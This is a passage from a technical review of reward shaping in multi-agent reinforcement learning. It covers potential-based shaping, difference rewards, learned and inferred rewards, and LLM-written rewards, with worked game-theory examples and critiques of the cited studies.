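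In other games the equilibria do change. Devlin and Kudenko use a coordination game in which two agents share all rewards. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky state. There, both agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. In one experiment, the agents received an extra 10 for entering the risky state and an extra 30 for choosing different actions there. Choosing different actions was then worth $10+30-10=30$, compared with 20 for choosing the same action and 9 for the safe route, so it became an equilibrium, which the agents learned.

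A small mistake can remove the guarantee. Suppose the designer of the repeated prisoner's dilemma forgets the discount factor and uses $\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)$. Agents who always cooperate now gain 3 in the first round, and no later shaping reward cancels it. The theorem doesn't cover rewards of this kind, so a designer who uses one has to find the equilibria of the particular game.

### Potential left over at the end of an episode

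Most training uses episodes that end. Grześ shows that after $N$ steps the extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^N\Phi_i(s_N)-\Phi_i(s_0).$$

The last state $s_N$ depends on what the agents did, so its potential can change their preferences.

A one-step prisoner's dilemma shows this. Let $\gamma=1$, and suppose the starting state has potential 0. The episode ends in a state with potential 3 if both agents cooperate and potential 0 otherwise.

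| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 becomes 6 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperation now earns 6 and defection earns 5, so mutual cooperation is a new equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent who cooperates alone gets 0. The same potential of 3 did not change the equilibria in the endless version of the game, because there the shaping always later subtracted what it had added.

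The same mistake can also create an equilibrium the designer would not want. Grześ takes the coordination game from Devlin and Kudenko, ends each episode after two moves, and gives a large potential to the state that follows mismatched actions. With $\gamma=1$, any potential above 20 makes a mismatch worth more than the 10 for matching, so the mismatch becomes an equilibrium. Matching and the safe route both stop being equilibria, because the first agent can do better by entering the risky state and choosing a different action from its partner.

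The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whichever state ends the episode, including when a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. The extra reward on the last step then cancels the potential that agents have built up. Grześ points out that leaving out this last extra reward does not work, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over.

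Giving all final states the same non-zero potential is safe if there is no discounting. With discounting, it is safe only if all episodes have the same length. At $\gamma=0.9$, a final potential of 10 adds 9 to the discounted return if the episode ends after one step, but only about 3.5 if it ends after ten, so agents gain by finishing early.

A designer can test the implementation in every episode by subtracting the discounted intended return from the discounted training return. The difference should be $-\Phi_i(s_0)$. Any other value means that the extra rewards do not cancel because of the final state, the discount factor or another error.

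### Very large populations

A mean-field game models a population so large that no single agent affects the overall distribution of agents across states. At equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to this distribution, which results when everyone follows that policy. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the invariance theorem to these games. The potential $g(s,\mu)$ can depend on an agent's own state $s$ and on the distribution $\mu$. An agent cannot change $\mu$, so it faces a single-agent problem in which the potentials cancel as before. The extended theorem also covers equilibria in which agents earn a bonus for randomising.

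The theorem covers games with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but it does not require the final potential to be 0. Without this condition it fails. In a counterexample based on one of the paper's games, all agents start in the centre and move left or right twice. After the first move, each agent receives a penalty equal to the share of agents on its side. The second move affects no reward, so agents are indifferent about it. If the left side has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has a potential of 0, shaping gives each agent an extra 1 for ending on the left, so agents are no longer indifferent. Setting the final potential to 0 restores the result.

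To illustrate the converse, Chen and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for each move to the left. They calculate that a quarter of the agents then go left first, instead of half. That share gives the population its highest average return, but it is not an equilibrium, because an agent that goes left first loses $1+0.25=1.25$ in reward while one that goes right loses 0.75, so agents on the left would do better by switching. At the actual equilibrium no agent goes left first, so Chen and colleagues are still correct that the penalty changes the equilibrium.

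### Potentials that depend on actions

If the potential depends on the joint action as well as the state, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi_i(s_0,a_0)$, where $a_0$ is the first joint action. An agent can therefore influence this sum through its first move. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, giving mutual cooperation a potential of $-3$ again raises its payoff from 3 to 6 and creates a new equilibrium, even if the final potential is 0.

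Garrido-Merchán says it is essential that an agent's potential does not depend on the other agents' actions. This is stricter than the proof requires. If the potential depends only on the state and the others' current actions, a deviating agent cannot change the first term, because the others choose their first actions at the same time as it does. For example, if each agent has a potential of $-3$ whenever its partner cooperates, then against a cooperator, cooperating now earns a reward of 6 and defecting earns 8, so defecting is still better by 2. The potential can also depend on the others' past actions if the state records them, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

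Garrido-Merchán's example of harmful dependence replaces each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. But this change is not potential-based, because no later term cancels the reward an agent receives from its partner's success.

Designers may also want a potential that depends on an agent's own actions, for example to recommend a pass in football. Devlin and Kudenko expected that such advice could keep the equilibria of a multi-agent game, but they did not prove it. This shaping lowers the value of each action by that action's potential, so the agent would have to add the potential back before comparing actions.

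### Potentials that change during training

The standard proof assumes a fixed potential, but many designers now learn or replace the potential during training. Suppose an agent enters a state whose potential is 2 and leaves after an update has raised that potential to 5. With $\gamma=1$, the agent gains 2 on arrival and loses 5 on departure, a net loss of 3 unrelated to the task.

The repair is to give each potential a time as well as a state:

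$$F_i(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\Phi_i(s',t')-\Phi_i(s,t).$$

In practice, this means recording a state's potential on arrival and using the same number on departure, so the sum telescopes as before. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit this form to a 2012 paper by Devlin and Kudenko.

Bahrpeyma names three parts of modern training systems that can affect whether such guarantees hold: replay buffers, learned value estimates and reward normalisation. A replay buffer stores old experience for reuse. If the stored rewards already include the shaping term, the learner may combine a step into a state under an old potential with a step out of it under a new one, and the potential terms for that state no longer cancel. It is safer to store the unshaped reward and recalculate the shaping term, using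 one version of the potential for every step in an update. The learned values must still adjust whenever the potential changes. Normalisation causes a similar problem if its scaling factor changes during an episode, because a bonus and the later deduction meant to cancel it may then be scaled differently.

Ma and colleagues use changing potentials in a football simulator. They found that standard training produced players who held no useful formation, and wanted teams to play in ways that people would recognise as sensible. Their potential is a similarity score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares a picture of the pitch with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". A second, larger model uses replays and training records to choose the next potential from a prepared set. The potential is 0 in the final state,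 as the theorem requires. If the second model switches potentials only between episodes, each episode uses a single potential and the terms cancel.

The team reports a higher win rate and play closer to human common sense. But if the shaping keeps the equilibria, it also keeps any exploit that was already an equilibrium, just as it would keep mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Any improvement in style must then come from how learning proceeds, including which existing equilibrium it approaches and how close it gets.

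### Difference rewards in a single step

Difference rewards do not use potentials, but under certain conditions they also keep the equilibria. Let $G(a)$ be the team's reward for joint action $a$, and let $c_i$ be a fixed default action for agent $i$, such as staying idle. The agent's difference reward is

$$D_i(a)=G(a)-G(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

The term subtracted in agent $i$'s difference reward does not depend on $i$'s action. If $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, its difference reward and the team reward therefore both change by $G(a_i',a_{-i})-G(a_i,a_{-i})$. Garrido-Merchán uses this to prove that a one-step team game keeps its pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises. The same argument holds for expected rewards, so the game also keeps its equilibria with randomisation.

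Difference rewards keep the equilibria of the game in which every agent receives the team reward. These may differ from the equilibria of the game in which agents receive their own payoffs. For example, if the team reward in the prisoner's dilemma is the sum of both payoffs, cooperation is dominant under the team reward and under difference rewards, but not under the agents' own payoffs.

Garrido-Merchán also discusses the Shapley value, a sensible way of dividing credit that can change the equilibria. It averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which agents could switch from their default to their chosen actions. Unlike difference rewards, Shapley credits add up to the team's gain over the all-default outcome. Suppose two agents earn 3 as a team if both choose $a$, 2 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise, with $a$ as the default. Joint $a$ and joint $b$ are both equilibria of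 the team game. When both agents choose $b$, each gets a Shapley credit of $-0.5$, the average of $-3$ for switching first and $2$ for switching second. An agent that returns to $a$ gets 0 instead, so joint $b$ is no longer an equilibrium. Under difference rewards, joint $b$ remains an equilibrium, because choosing $b$ when the other agent does is better than choosing $a$ by 2.

### Difference rewards over many steps

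*A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) extends the argument to games with several states and several objectives. At each step, the difference reward is the team reward minus the reward the team would get if agent $i$'s state and action were replaced by defaults. The paper proves that within any one state, the agent's actions have the same order under the difference reward as under the team reward.

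This result concerns immediate rewards, but an equilibrium depends on returns. Over several steps, agent $i$ can influence the other agents' states, and the term that the designer subtracts later depends on those states. The equilibria can therefore change, as the following example shows.

Two warehouse robots work for two steps, and rewards are not discounted. In the first step, robot 1 can carry one pallet or clear an aisle for robot 2. If the aisle is clear, robot 2 can carry 10 pallets in the second step, while robot 1 has nothing to do. If the aisle is blocked, neither robot carries anything in the second step. Robot 1's default action is to stay idle.

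| Robot 1's choice | Team reward, step 1 | Team reward, step 2 | Robot 1's difference reward, step 1 | Robot 1's difference reward, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carry a pallet** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Clear the aisle** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Clearing the aisle gives the team a reward of 10 instead of 1. But in the second step, robot 2 would carry its 10 pallets with or without robot 1, so the difference reward subtracts all 10. Robot 1 therefore gets nothing for clearing the aisle and does better by carrying its single pallet. That choice is an equilibrium under difference rewards (Nash gap 0) but has a Nash gap of 9 under the team reward. Difference rewards still preserve the ranking of immediate rewards within each state, as Mannion and colleagues proved.

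Their experiment could not have revealed this problem, because its episodes last one step. Each of 100 simulated beachgoers, divided into two types, chooses one of five sections of a beach. The team scores points for sections that are neither crowded nor empty and that have a balanced mix of types. Across 50 runs, agents with difference rewards found 16 of the 19 best possible trade-offs between the two goals, while agents with the plain team reward found none. This is good evidence that difference rewards help agents learn in a large one-step game.

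The same experiment also tested potential-based shaping. One potential raised the average score for the quality and range of the trade-offs from 2.16 to 2.85, and another lowered it to 1.97. In a one-step episode with a final potential of 0, all of an agent's actions receive the same extra reward, so the potential could not have guided the agents' choice of section. If the final potentials were not 0, the agents were playing a different game, and the invariance theorem does not apply to these results.

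The designer can repair difference rewards over many steps by comparing whole episodes. The designer runs a second simulation in which robot 1 follows its default from the beginning, then subtracts that episode's team return from the actual one. The subtracted return depends only on the other robots' policies, so it cannot change robot 1's preferences. The idle episode returns 0 here, so clearing the aisle earns 10 and carrying the pallet earns 1. This method requires an extra simulation for each agent, and agents receive credit only at the end of the episode.

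COMA, a training method that Garrido-Merchán relates to difference rewards, avoids the problem differently. It compares the long-run team value of an agent's chosen action with that of alternative actions in the same state. It uses this comparison only to adjust the policy and doesn't add it to the rewards, so the agents are still playing the team game. If the alternative is staying idle, clearing the aisle scores $10-0=10$ in the first step and carrying the pallet scores $1-0=1$.

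## Rewards learned from rankings or inferred from behaviour

A designer who writes a shaping term by hand can check whether it is potential-based. A learned reward is usually a neural network without that form, so any guarantee about its equilibria has to come from the data used to train it. Some methods learn the reward from rankings of past play, and others infer it from demonstrations by agents whose goals are unknown. In both cases, many rewards can fit the data equally well but have different equilibria.

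### Fitting a reward to rankings

A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in an episode or part of one. Suppose a person or a program compares trajectories in pairs and picks the better one each time. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the discounted sum of learned rewards along trajectory $\tau$. The usual model gives the probability that $\tau'$ is better than $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau\prec\tau')=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau')}}{e^{\hat R(\tau)}+e^{\hat R(\tau')}}.$$

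Training adjusts the network to minimise the pairwise logistic loss, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over the observed rankings. If the better trajectory's learned return is higher by 1, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.73, and that ranking adds 0.31 to the loss. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts the added loss to 0.05.

Widening the gap between a higher-ranked return and a lower-ranked one always lowers the loss. Rankings without mistakes therefore determine the order of the returns but not the size of the gaps, which depends on the network and the length of training.

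*ARMS*, by Elie Abboud and Oren Gal, uses this loss for games in which the environment rarely gives a reward. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents train only on the current learned reward, using any standard algorithm, and store short segments of their play. In the second, the method draws pairs of segments, ranks them for each agent by the reward the environment gave that agent, and updates the reward network. (The printed formula for $P$ swaps the two returns, which would reverse every ranking.) In the experiments, all agents share one reward network, which calculates each agent's reward from that agent's own observation and action.

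### What an identical ranking preserves

Abboud and Gal state that if each agent's learned reward ranks all trajectories in the same order as its original reward, the two games have the same Nash equilibria. Their proof holds every agent's policy fixed except one's. If the environment is deterministic and the other agents never randomise, each deterministic policy of that agent leads to exactly one trajectory. The best policy is the one that leads to the best trajectory, which is the same under both rewards because they give the same ranking. Each agent therefore has the same best responses under both rewards.

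This argument fails if a co-player randomises. A policy can then lead to several trajectories, and the agent has to weigh the chance of a good one against the chance of a bad one, which requires the sizes of the returns as well as their order. The theorem explicitly assumes deterministic transitions. Its proof also treats the co-players' moves as deterministic, even though the paper defines policies as probabilities over actions.

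A simple game of heads or tails shows the problem. Player 1 wants their choices to match and prefers heads, while player 2 wants them to differ.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell one player would rather switch, so the only equilibrium has both players randomising. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if heads and tails have the same expected payoff. If player 2 plays heads with probability $q$, this means $2q=1-q$, so $q=1/3$. If a learned reward gives player 1 a payoff of 10 instead of 2 for matching on heads, the ranking stays the same, but the condition becomes $10q=1-q$, so $q=1/11$. Player 1 still plays heads half the time, because player 2's payoffs have not changed.

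The new equilibrium has a Nash gap of 0 in the shaped game. In the intended game, player 1 earns $6/11$ on average and could earn $10/11$ by always playing tails, so the gap is $4/11$.

The claim does hold for pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises, as long as the environment is deterministic. For example, any reward that keeps the ranking of outcomes in the one-round prisoner's dilemma keeps mutual defection as the only equilibrium. But even when the pure equilibria stay the same, changing the differences between rewards can affect which one the agents reach. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together gives each agent 4, hunting a hare gives 3 and hunting the stag alone gives 1. An agent prefers the stag if its partner chooses it with a probability above 2/3. If a learned reward gives 3.1 instead of 4 for hunting the stag together, the ranking and both pure equilibria stay the same,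 but the threshold rises to about 0.95. Agents that begin by choosing at random are then less likely to settle on the stag.

In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers changes to one-step games that calculate each new payoff from its old value alone. The paper proves that such a change keeps the Nash equilibria of every game if and only if, for each agent, it multiplies all payoffs by one positive number and adds an amount that depends only on the other agents' actions. The change in the heads-or-tails game breaks this rule because it multiplies player 1's advantage from matching by five when player 2 plays heads but leaves it unchanged when player 2 plays tails.

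### From an exact ranking to a fitted network

A trained network may not reproduce the ranking, and some networks cannot represent it. In the one-round stag hunt, an agent doesn't see its partner's choice before acting, so a reward that depends only on the agent's own observation and action has one value for the stag and one for the hare. If the two values differ, the action with the higher value is dominant, and one of the two pure equilibria disappears. This restriction matters less in the ARMS experiments, where each agent can see nearby agents and obstacles, but the problem remains whenever payoffs depend on something the network does not receive.

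The rankings are also incomplete. ARMS compares segments of 16 steps from episodes of 256 steps. In most of its experiments, the environment delivers the accumulated reward every 20 steps, so about a fifth of the segments contain no reward. With a delay of 30 steps, nearly half contain none. A segment that does contain a reward may get credit for progress the agent made before the segment began.

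A low average loss does not rule out a serious mistake either, because a best response depends on the top of the ranking. If the network ranks a single bad trajectory above the best one, an agent that optimises well will choose the bad trajectory, even if every other pair is in the right order. Abboud and Gal illustrate their learned reward with two routes to a goal, where the rewards add up to 0.20 on the shorter route and 0.22 on the longer one. The shorter route yields more reward only if the agent uses the time it saves to collect further reward, but Abboud and Gal take these totals as evidence that shorter routes yield more.

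### Agents that step back and forth

The experiments place 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20 by 20 grid with obstacles on 30% of the squares. Each agent has to reach a goal without colliding with the others, and then gets a new goal. A route planner marks waypoints, and an agent gets a reward of 0.01 each time it steps onto one. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with a potential based on distance to the goal. They scored all three by the original reward, without the delay.

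The table gives results for agents that each learn from their own value estimates. Throughput is the total number of goals the agents reach per time step, and the exploration coefficient controls how strongly training encourages random actions.

| Agents | Reward, no shaping | Reward, potential-based | Reward, ARMS | ARMS throughput, exploration 0.023 | ARMS throughput, exploration 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
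| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 0.010 | 0.118 |

ARMS collected far more reward than the alternatives at every team size, but it had no advantage when the environment gave a reward at every step, as expected of a method for sparse rewards. These reward figures come from training with the low exploration coefficient, which produced policies that almost never reached a goal. Their throughput of 0.002 is about one goal every two episodes for the whole team.

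The agents had learned to collect a small reward about half the time by stepping back and forth. Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop. Early in training, agents block one another and produce similar, repetitive segments. The reward network is trained on these segments, so it learns little about other behaviour. The agents then adapt to the learned reward and produce more of the same behaviour.

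More exploration gave the reward network more varied play and raised throughput. With 32 agents, the team reached about 30 goals per episode. With 8 agents and a training method that shares value estimates, throughput rose only from 0.003 to 0.005. The throughput figures cover only ARMS, so we can't tell from them whether agents trained without it would have reached more goals. On 50 new maps, ARMS agents trained with the higher coefficient collided less. With 32 agents, they had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the potential.

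An agent that walks steadily along its route earns a reward at every step, so stepping back and forth is not a best response unless other agents block the way. The failure therefore seems to come from the learning process rather than a bad equilibrium, and a proof that the learned reward preserves the equilibria would not have prevented it. Abboud and Gal did not measure Nash gaps, which could have distinguished between the two explanations. They found the problem by counting the goals agents reached, because even the original reward was only a proxy for reaching them.

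### Inferring a reward from observed play

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour instead of rankings. It assumes that the observed agents act well by their own standards and looks for rewards that would make their behaviour optimal. With several agents, the observed policies must be an equilibrium under those rewards. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the set of all such rewards, called the feasible set.

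An observer who sees two hunters always go for the stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to a hare while the other hunts the stag. This gives one inequality for each hunter and leaves their payoffs in the other outcomes unrestricted. Freihaut and Ramponi give two feasible rewards with different equilibria. In one, the stag is dominant, so both choosing hares is no longer an equilibrium. In the other, both hunters lose 10 if both choose hares, and there are new equilibria in which one hunts the stag and the other takes a hare.

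Freihaut and Ramponi propose judging an inferred reward by computing an equilibrium of the game it defines and measuring the Nash gap of those policies in the true game. This test covers only the computed equilibrium, and any other equilibria of the inferred reward may have large gaps in the true game. Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a stricter feasible set, containing only rewards that support every equilibrium of the original game, but an observer would first have to know all those equilibria.

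More information is available if agents sometimes take inferior actions. In a common model, agents receive a bonus for randomising, and the resulting equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium. For a one-step game, each agent's action probabilities then satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_i(a')}=\beta\big(\bar r_i(a)-\bar r_i(a')\big),$$

where $\bar r_i(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ against the co-players' policies and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. If $\beta$ is known, action frequencies reveal differences in average payoffs. They do not reveal the payoff for each combination of actions, as Freihaut and Ramponi point out.

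For example, suppose an agent with $\beta=1$ has a partner who hunts the stag 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, choosing the stag gives the agent 1 more than choosing the hare if its partner hunts the stag, and 2 less if its partner takes a hare. The stag's average advantage is $0.9\times1-0.1\times2=0.7$, so the agent chooses it 67% of the time. A different reward, in which the stag is worth 0.7 more whatever the partner does, predicts the same 67%. The predictions differ only when the partner's behaviour changes. If the partner hunts the stag half the time, the true reward predicts that the agent will choose it 38% of the time, while the other reward still predicts 67%.

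Some studies avoid the problem by restricting the possible rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards in a zero-sum game are identifiable up to a constant if each reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on a different agent's action. This assumption excludes the stag hunt, where the better action depends on the partner's choice. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also studies zero-sum games with a bonus for randomising, and aims to recover every reward that fits the observed equilibrium. A designer can then calculate the equilibria for several of these rewards instead of relying on one.

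The bonus for randomising does not necessarily make the equilibrium unique. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that it does, but Chen and colleagues, who work with very large populations, claim uniqueness only when the bonus is large relative to the rewards. Uniqueness also depends on the size of the bonus in the stag hunt. With $\beta=1$ there is a single equilibrium, in which each agent hunts the stag about 20% of the time. With $\beta=5$, a smaller bonus, there is one equilibrium in which both hunt the stag about 99% of the time and another in which they almost never do. In that case, even someone who had inferred the reward perfectly could not predict from it which equilibrium the agents will reach.

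### Observing an agent with different partners

Adding a second partner solves the problem in the example with the unreliable partner. The stag's average advantage is 0.7 against a partner who hunts it 90% of the time and $-0.5$ against one who hunts it half the time. These averages give two equations for the gain and the loss, and the only solution is the true gain of 1 and loss of 2.

More data from the first partner would not have helped. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a general result of this kind for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They construct a game in which no algorithm that observes the follower's response to a single leader policy can reliably find a near-optimal policy for the leader, however many observations it has. They instead choose the leader's policies so that the responses are informative.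 After $K$ interactions, the leader's shortfall is then at most of order $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that describe the follower's reward. No method can reduce the shortfall faster than $1/\sqrt K$ in every game.

The partners' policies also have to differ enough. Suppose the second partner hunts the stag 89% of the time instead of half the time. The stag's advantage is then 0.67 with the second partner, compared with 0.70 with the first. In theory, these two values still determine both unknowns, but an error of 0.01 in the difference between them changes the estimated sum of the gain and the loss by 1, when the true sum is 3. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that ten times less variation in a rival's policy requires about a hundred times as much data, or about ten thousand times as much if the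 payoff depends on two rivals jointly.

The case study is American Airlines' decisions to serve routes on which its rival Southwest also appears. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so there was little variation to learn from. Even the most precise estimate of how Southwest's presence affected American's payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9.

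Games with several states need even more variation. Without restrictions on the payoffs, Liu and Lin require at least three different rival policies for a game with two states and two rival actions. They also require two sets of transition probabilities, because a potential-based change in the payoffs doesn't affect behaviour if the transitions stay the same.

### Separating altruism from an agent's own preferences

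An agent may also care about its partners' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this for a group of $n$ agents as

$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward, or what it wants for itself, and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism. An agent with $\lambda_i=0$ is selfish, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ wants to harm the others. In this model, an agent's altruism is the same towards everyone.

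An observer who watches only one group of agents often can't tell whether an agent values a result for its own sake or because it helps a partner. Suppose a warehouse robot clears an aisle, and its partner then carries pallets through it. The robot may value a clear aisle, or it may value its partner's success. The observer can learn more by pairing the robot with a partner that gains nothing from a clear aisle.

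Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that data from one group leave the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows everyone's altruism. The remaining ambiguity has the form of potential-based shaping, with the next state's expected potential averaged over the partners' observed policies. If the partners later behave differently, that average is wrong and the terms no longer cancel, so two rewards that fit the group equally well can lead to different equilibria.

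If every agent appears in two groups whose behaviour differs enough, the observer can determine each agent's altruism exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant. The behaviour differs enough when the transition probabilities that each agent faces with its different partners meet the theorem's condition. A population with one more agent than the group size can be enough, because the observer can then form different groups. The theorem also assumes quantal response equilibria and a known $\beta$, although the practical methods can estimate $\beta$.

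The team tested this in random games with 512 states, where four agents played in groups of three. All methods had 200 trajectories in total. On a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing, the best method's error for altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one. Using several groups helped a method that assumed quantal response equilibria much less, reducing its error from 0.059 to 0.040. That assumption was correct for the simulated agents, which may have given the method an advantage it would not have with real people.

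In a more practical test, Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. They inferred the chefs' preferences to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism, then compared a chef's return with this partner to the return with a partner given the true rewards. The error was 0.025 with data from all three pairs and 0.330 with data from one. They also found that when a method confuses altruism with intrinsic reward, a partner designed to be altruistic can behave adversarially.

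### Rewards written by language models

A more recent approach is to describe the task in words and have a language model write the reward as code. The best-known system, Eureka, gives the model the environment's source code and asks for a batch of candidate rewards. It trains a policy with each one and returns the results to the model, which then improves the best candidates. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, and argues that language models will make hand-written rewards obsolete for multi-agent systems too.

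The evidence for this is thin, as Su and colleagues partly acknowledge. Eureka's results come from single agents, and there are still few direct demonstrations with several agents. Eureka also needs a separate score to choose between its candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka cannot determine what good performance is. Another system, CARD, uses a language model to judge the resulting behaviour, which removes the need for a human judge. But if the model misunderstands the task, it may make the same mistake in both the reward and its judgement of the outcome.

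Most of the multi-agent work concerns cooperative teams. *LERO* (2025) uses a language model and an evolutionary search to find rewards that assign credit to individual agents. LAMARL has controlled physical robots. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), it reports an average improvement of 185.9% in sample efficiency, which measures only how quickly agents learn.

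*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) comes closer to the question. It warns of "incentive drift", in which a generated reward leads teammates to compete, and measures how closely the agents' actions depend on one another. *GARDEN* (2026), which presents a rival method, notes that the earlier study selects rewards by the task's own sparse return and evaluates each one in the scenario used to design it. GARDEN instead tests the same reward across a family of related tasks.

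Choosing rewards by the task's own return is a sensible safeguard for a team with one owner, since a reward cannot be chosen merely because it gives large bonuses. The dependence between actions is harder to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is zero whether both agents always cooperate or both always defect, because neither agent's action varies. Su and colleagues say the field has no standard benchmarks for such systems and call for measures of whether behaviour matches the description.

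Unlike a reward computed by a neural network, one written as code is readable, so a designer can work out the new payoffs in a small game. Suppose a language model responds to a request for better coordination in the prisoner's dilemma by adding 2.5 whenever both agents choose the same action. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 5.5, more than the 5 an agent gets by defecting alone, so it becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection now gives each agent 3.5 instead of 1, while an agent that cooperates alone still gets 0. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and an agent that switches to cooperation on its own now loses 3.5 instead of 1.

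## Exact calculation of equilibria in small games

If a game is small enough to write as a payoff table, a designer can work out the effect of a shaped reward without training any agents. The designer replaces each payoff with its shaped value, finds all the equilibria of the new table, and scores each one with the original payoffs.

The designer finds the pure equilibria by checking every cell of the payoff table and keeping those where no agent could gain by changing its action alone. With two agents, the designer can find the mixed equilibria by picking a set of actions for each agent to randomise over and solving for the probabilities that make each agent indifferent between the actions in its set. The solution is an equilibrium if the probabilities are valid and neither agent could do better with an action outside its set. Trying every pair of sets finds all the equilibria, although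 ties between payoffs can produce a continuous range of them.

### Reward exchange in the prisoner's dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define reward exchange in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ ends up with

$$r_i'=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

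In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, this gives each agent the following rewards.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | $5(1-s)$ |
| **Defect** | $5s$ | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if $3>5s$, which means $s<0.6$, and against a defector if $5(1-s)>1$, which means $s<0.8$. The equilibria therefore depend on $s$ as follows.

| Share kept | Equilibria | Intended welfare |
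|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Both cooperate | 6 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | One cooperates and the other defects (either way round) | 5 |
| | Both cooperate with probability $4-5s$ | Between 2 and 6, depending on $s$ |
| Above 0.8 | Both defect | 2 |

At $s=0.7$, a lone cooperator gets 1.5 and a lone defector gets 3.5. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, an agent is indifferent when

$$3p+1.5(1-p)=3.5p+(1-p),$$

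so $p=1/2$. When both agents randomise in this way, welfare is 6 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The average is 4.5, compared with an optimum of 6. A designer who looked only for pure equilibria would report a welfare of 5 and miss this worse one.

Correlated equilibria have a still wider range of welfare. With only two actions per agent, they are the same as the coarse correlated equilibria that the average play of no-regret learners approaches. At $s=0.7$, their welfare ranges from 4 to about 5.33. In the worst one, a mediator picks mutual defection or either of the two outcomes with a lone defector, each with probability 1/3. An agent told to defect then faces a cooperator half the time, and its expected payoff is 2.25 whether it obeys or cooperates instead.

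At exactly $s=0.6$, defecting against a cooperator earns the same as cooperating, so outcomes with one defector are still equilibria. A designer who wants mutual cooperation to be the only equilibrium must choose $s$ below 0.6.

Reward exchange does not change the sum of the rewards, so intended welfare equals shaped welfare, but it does change the agents' individual returns. When one agent defects at $s=0.7$, the original payoffs are 5 and 0, but the agents end up with 3.5 and 1.5 if they actually make the transfers. A designer who cares about the worse-off agent therefore needs to know whether the transfers actually happen.

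### Does summing the rewards solve the dilemma?

With two agents, $s=0.5$ gives each agent half the total reward, which leads to the same choices as giving both the full total. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* argues that this kind of team reward makes cooperation preferable because cooperation increases the total. This holds in the game above, where every switch to cooperation raises the total.

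Now change the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 4 and the lone cooperator's from 0 to $-3$.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 (total 6) | −3, 4 (total 1) |
| **Defect** | 4, −3 (total 1) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of $-3$ against a defector. But if both agents receive the sum of their payoffs, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperating alone lowers the sum from 2 to 1, even though switching together would raise it to 6.

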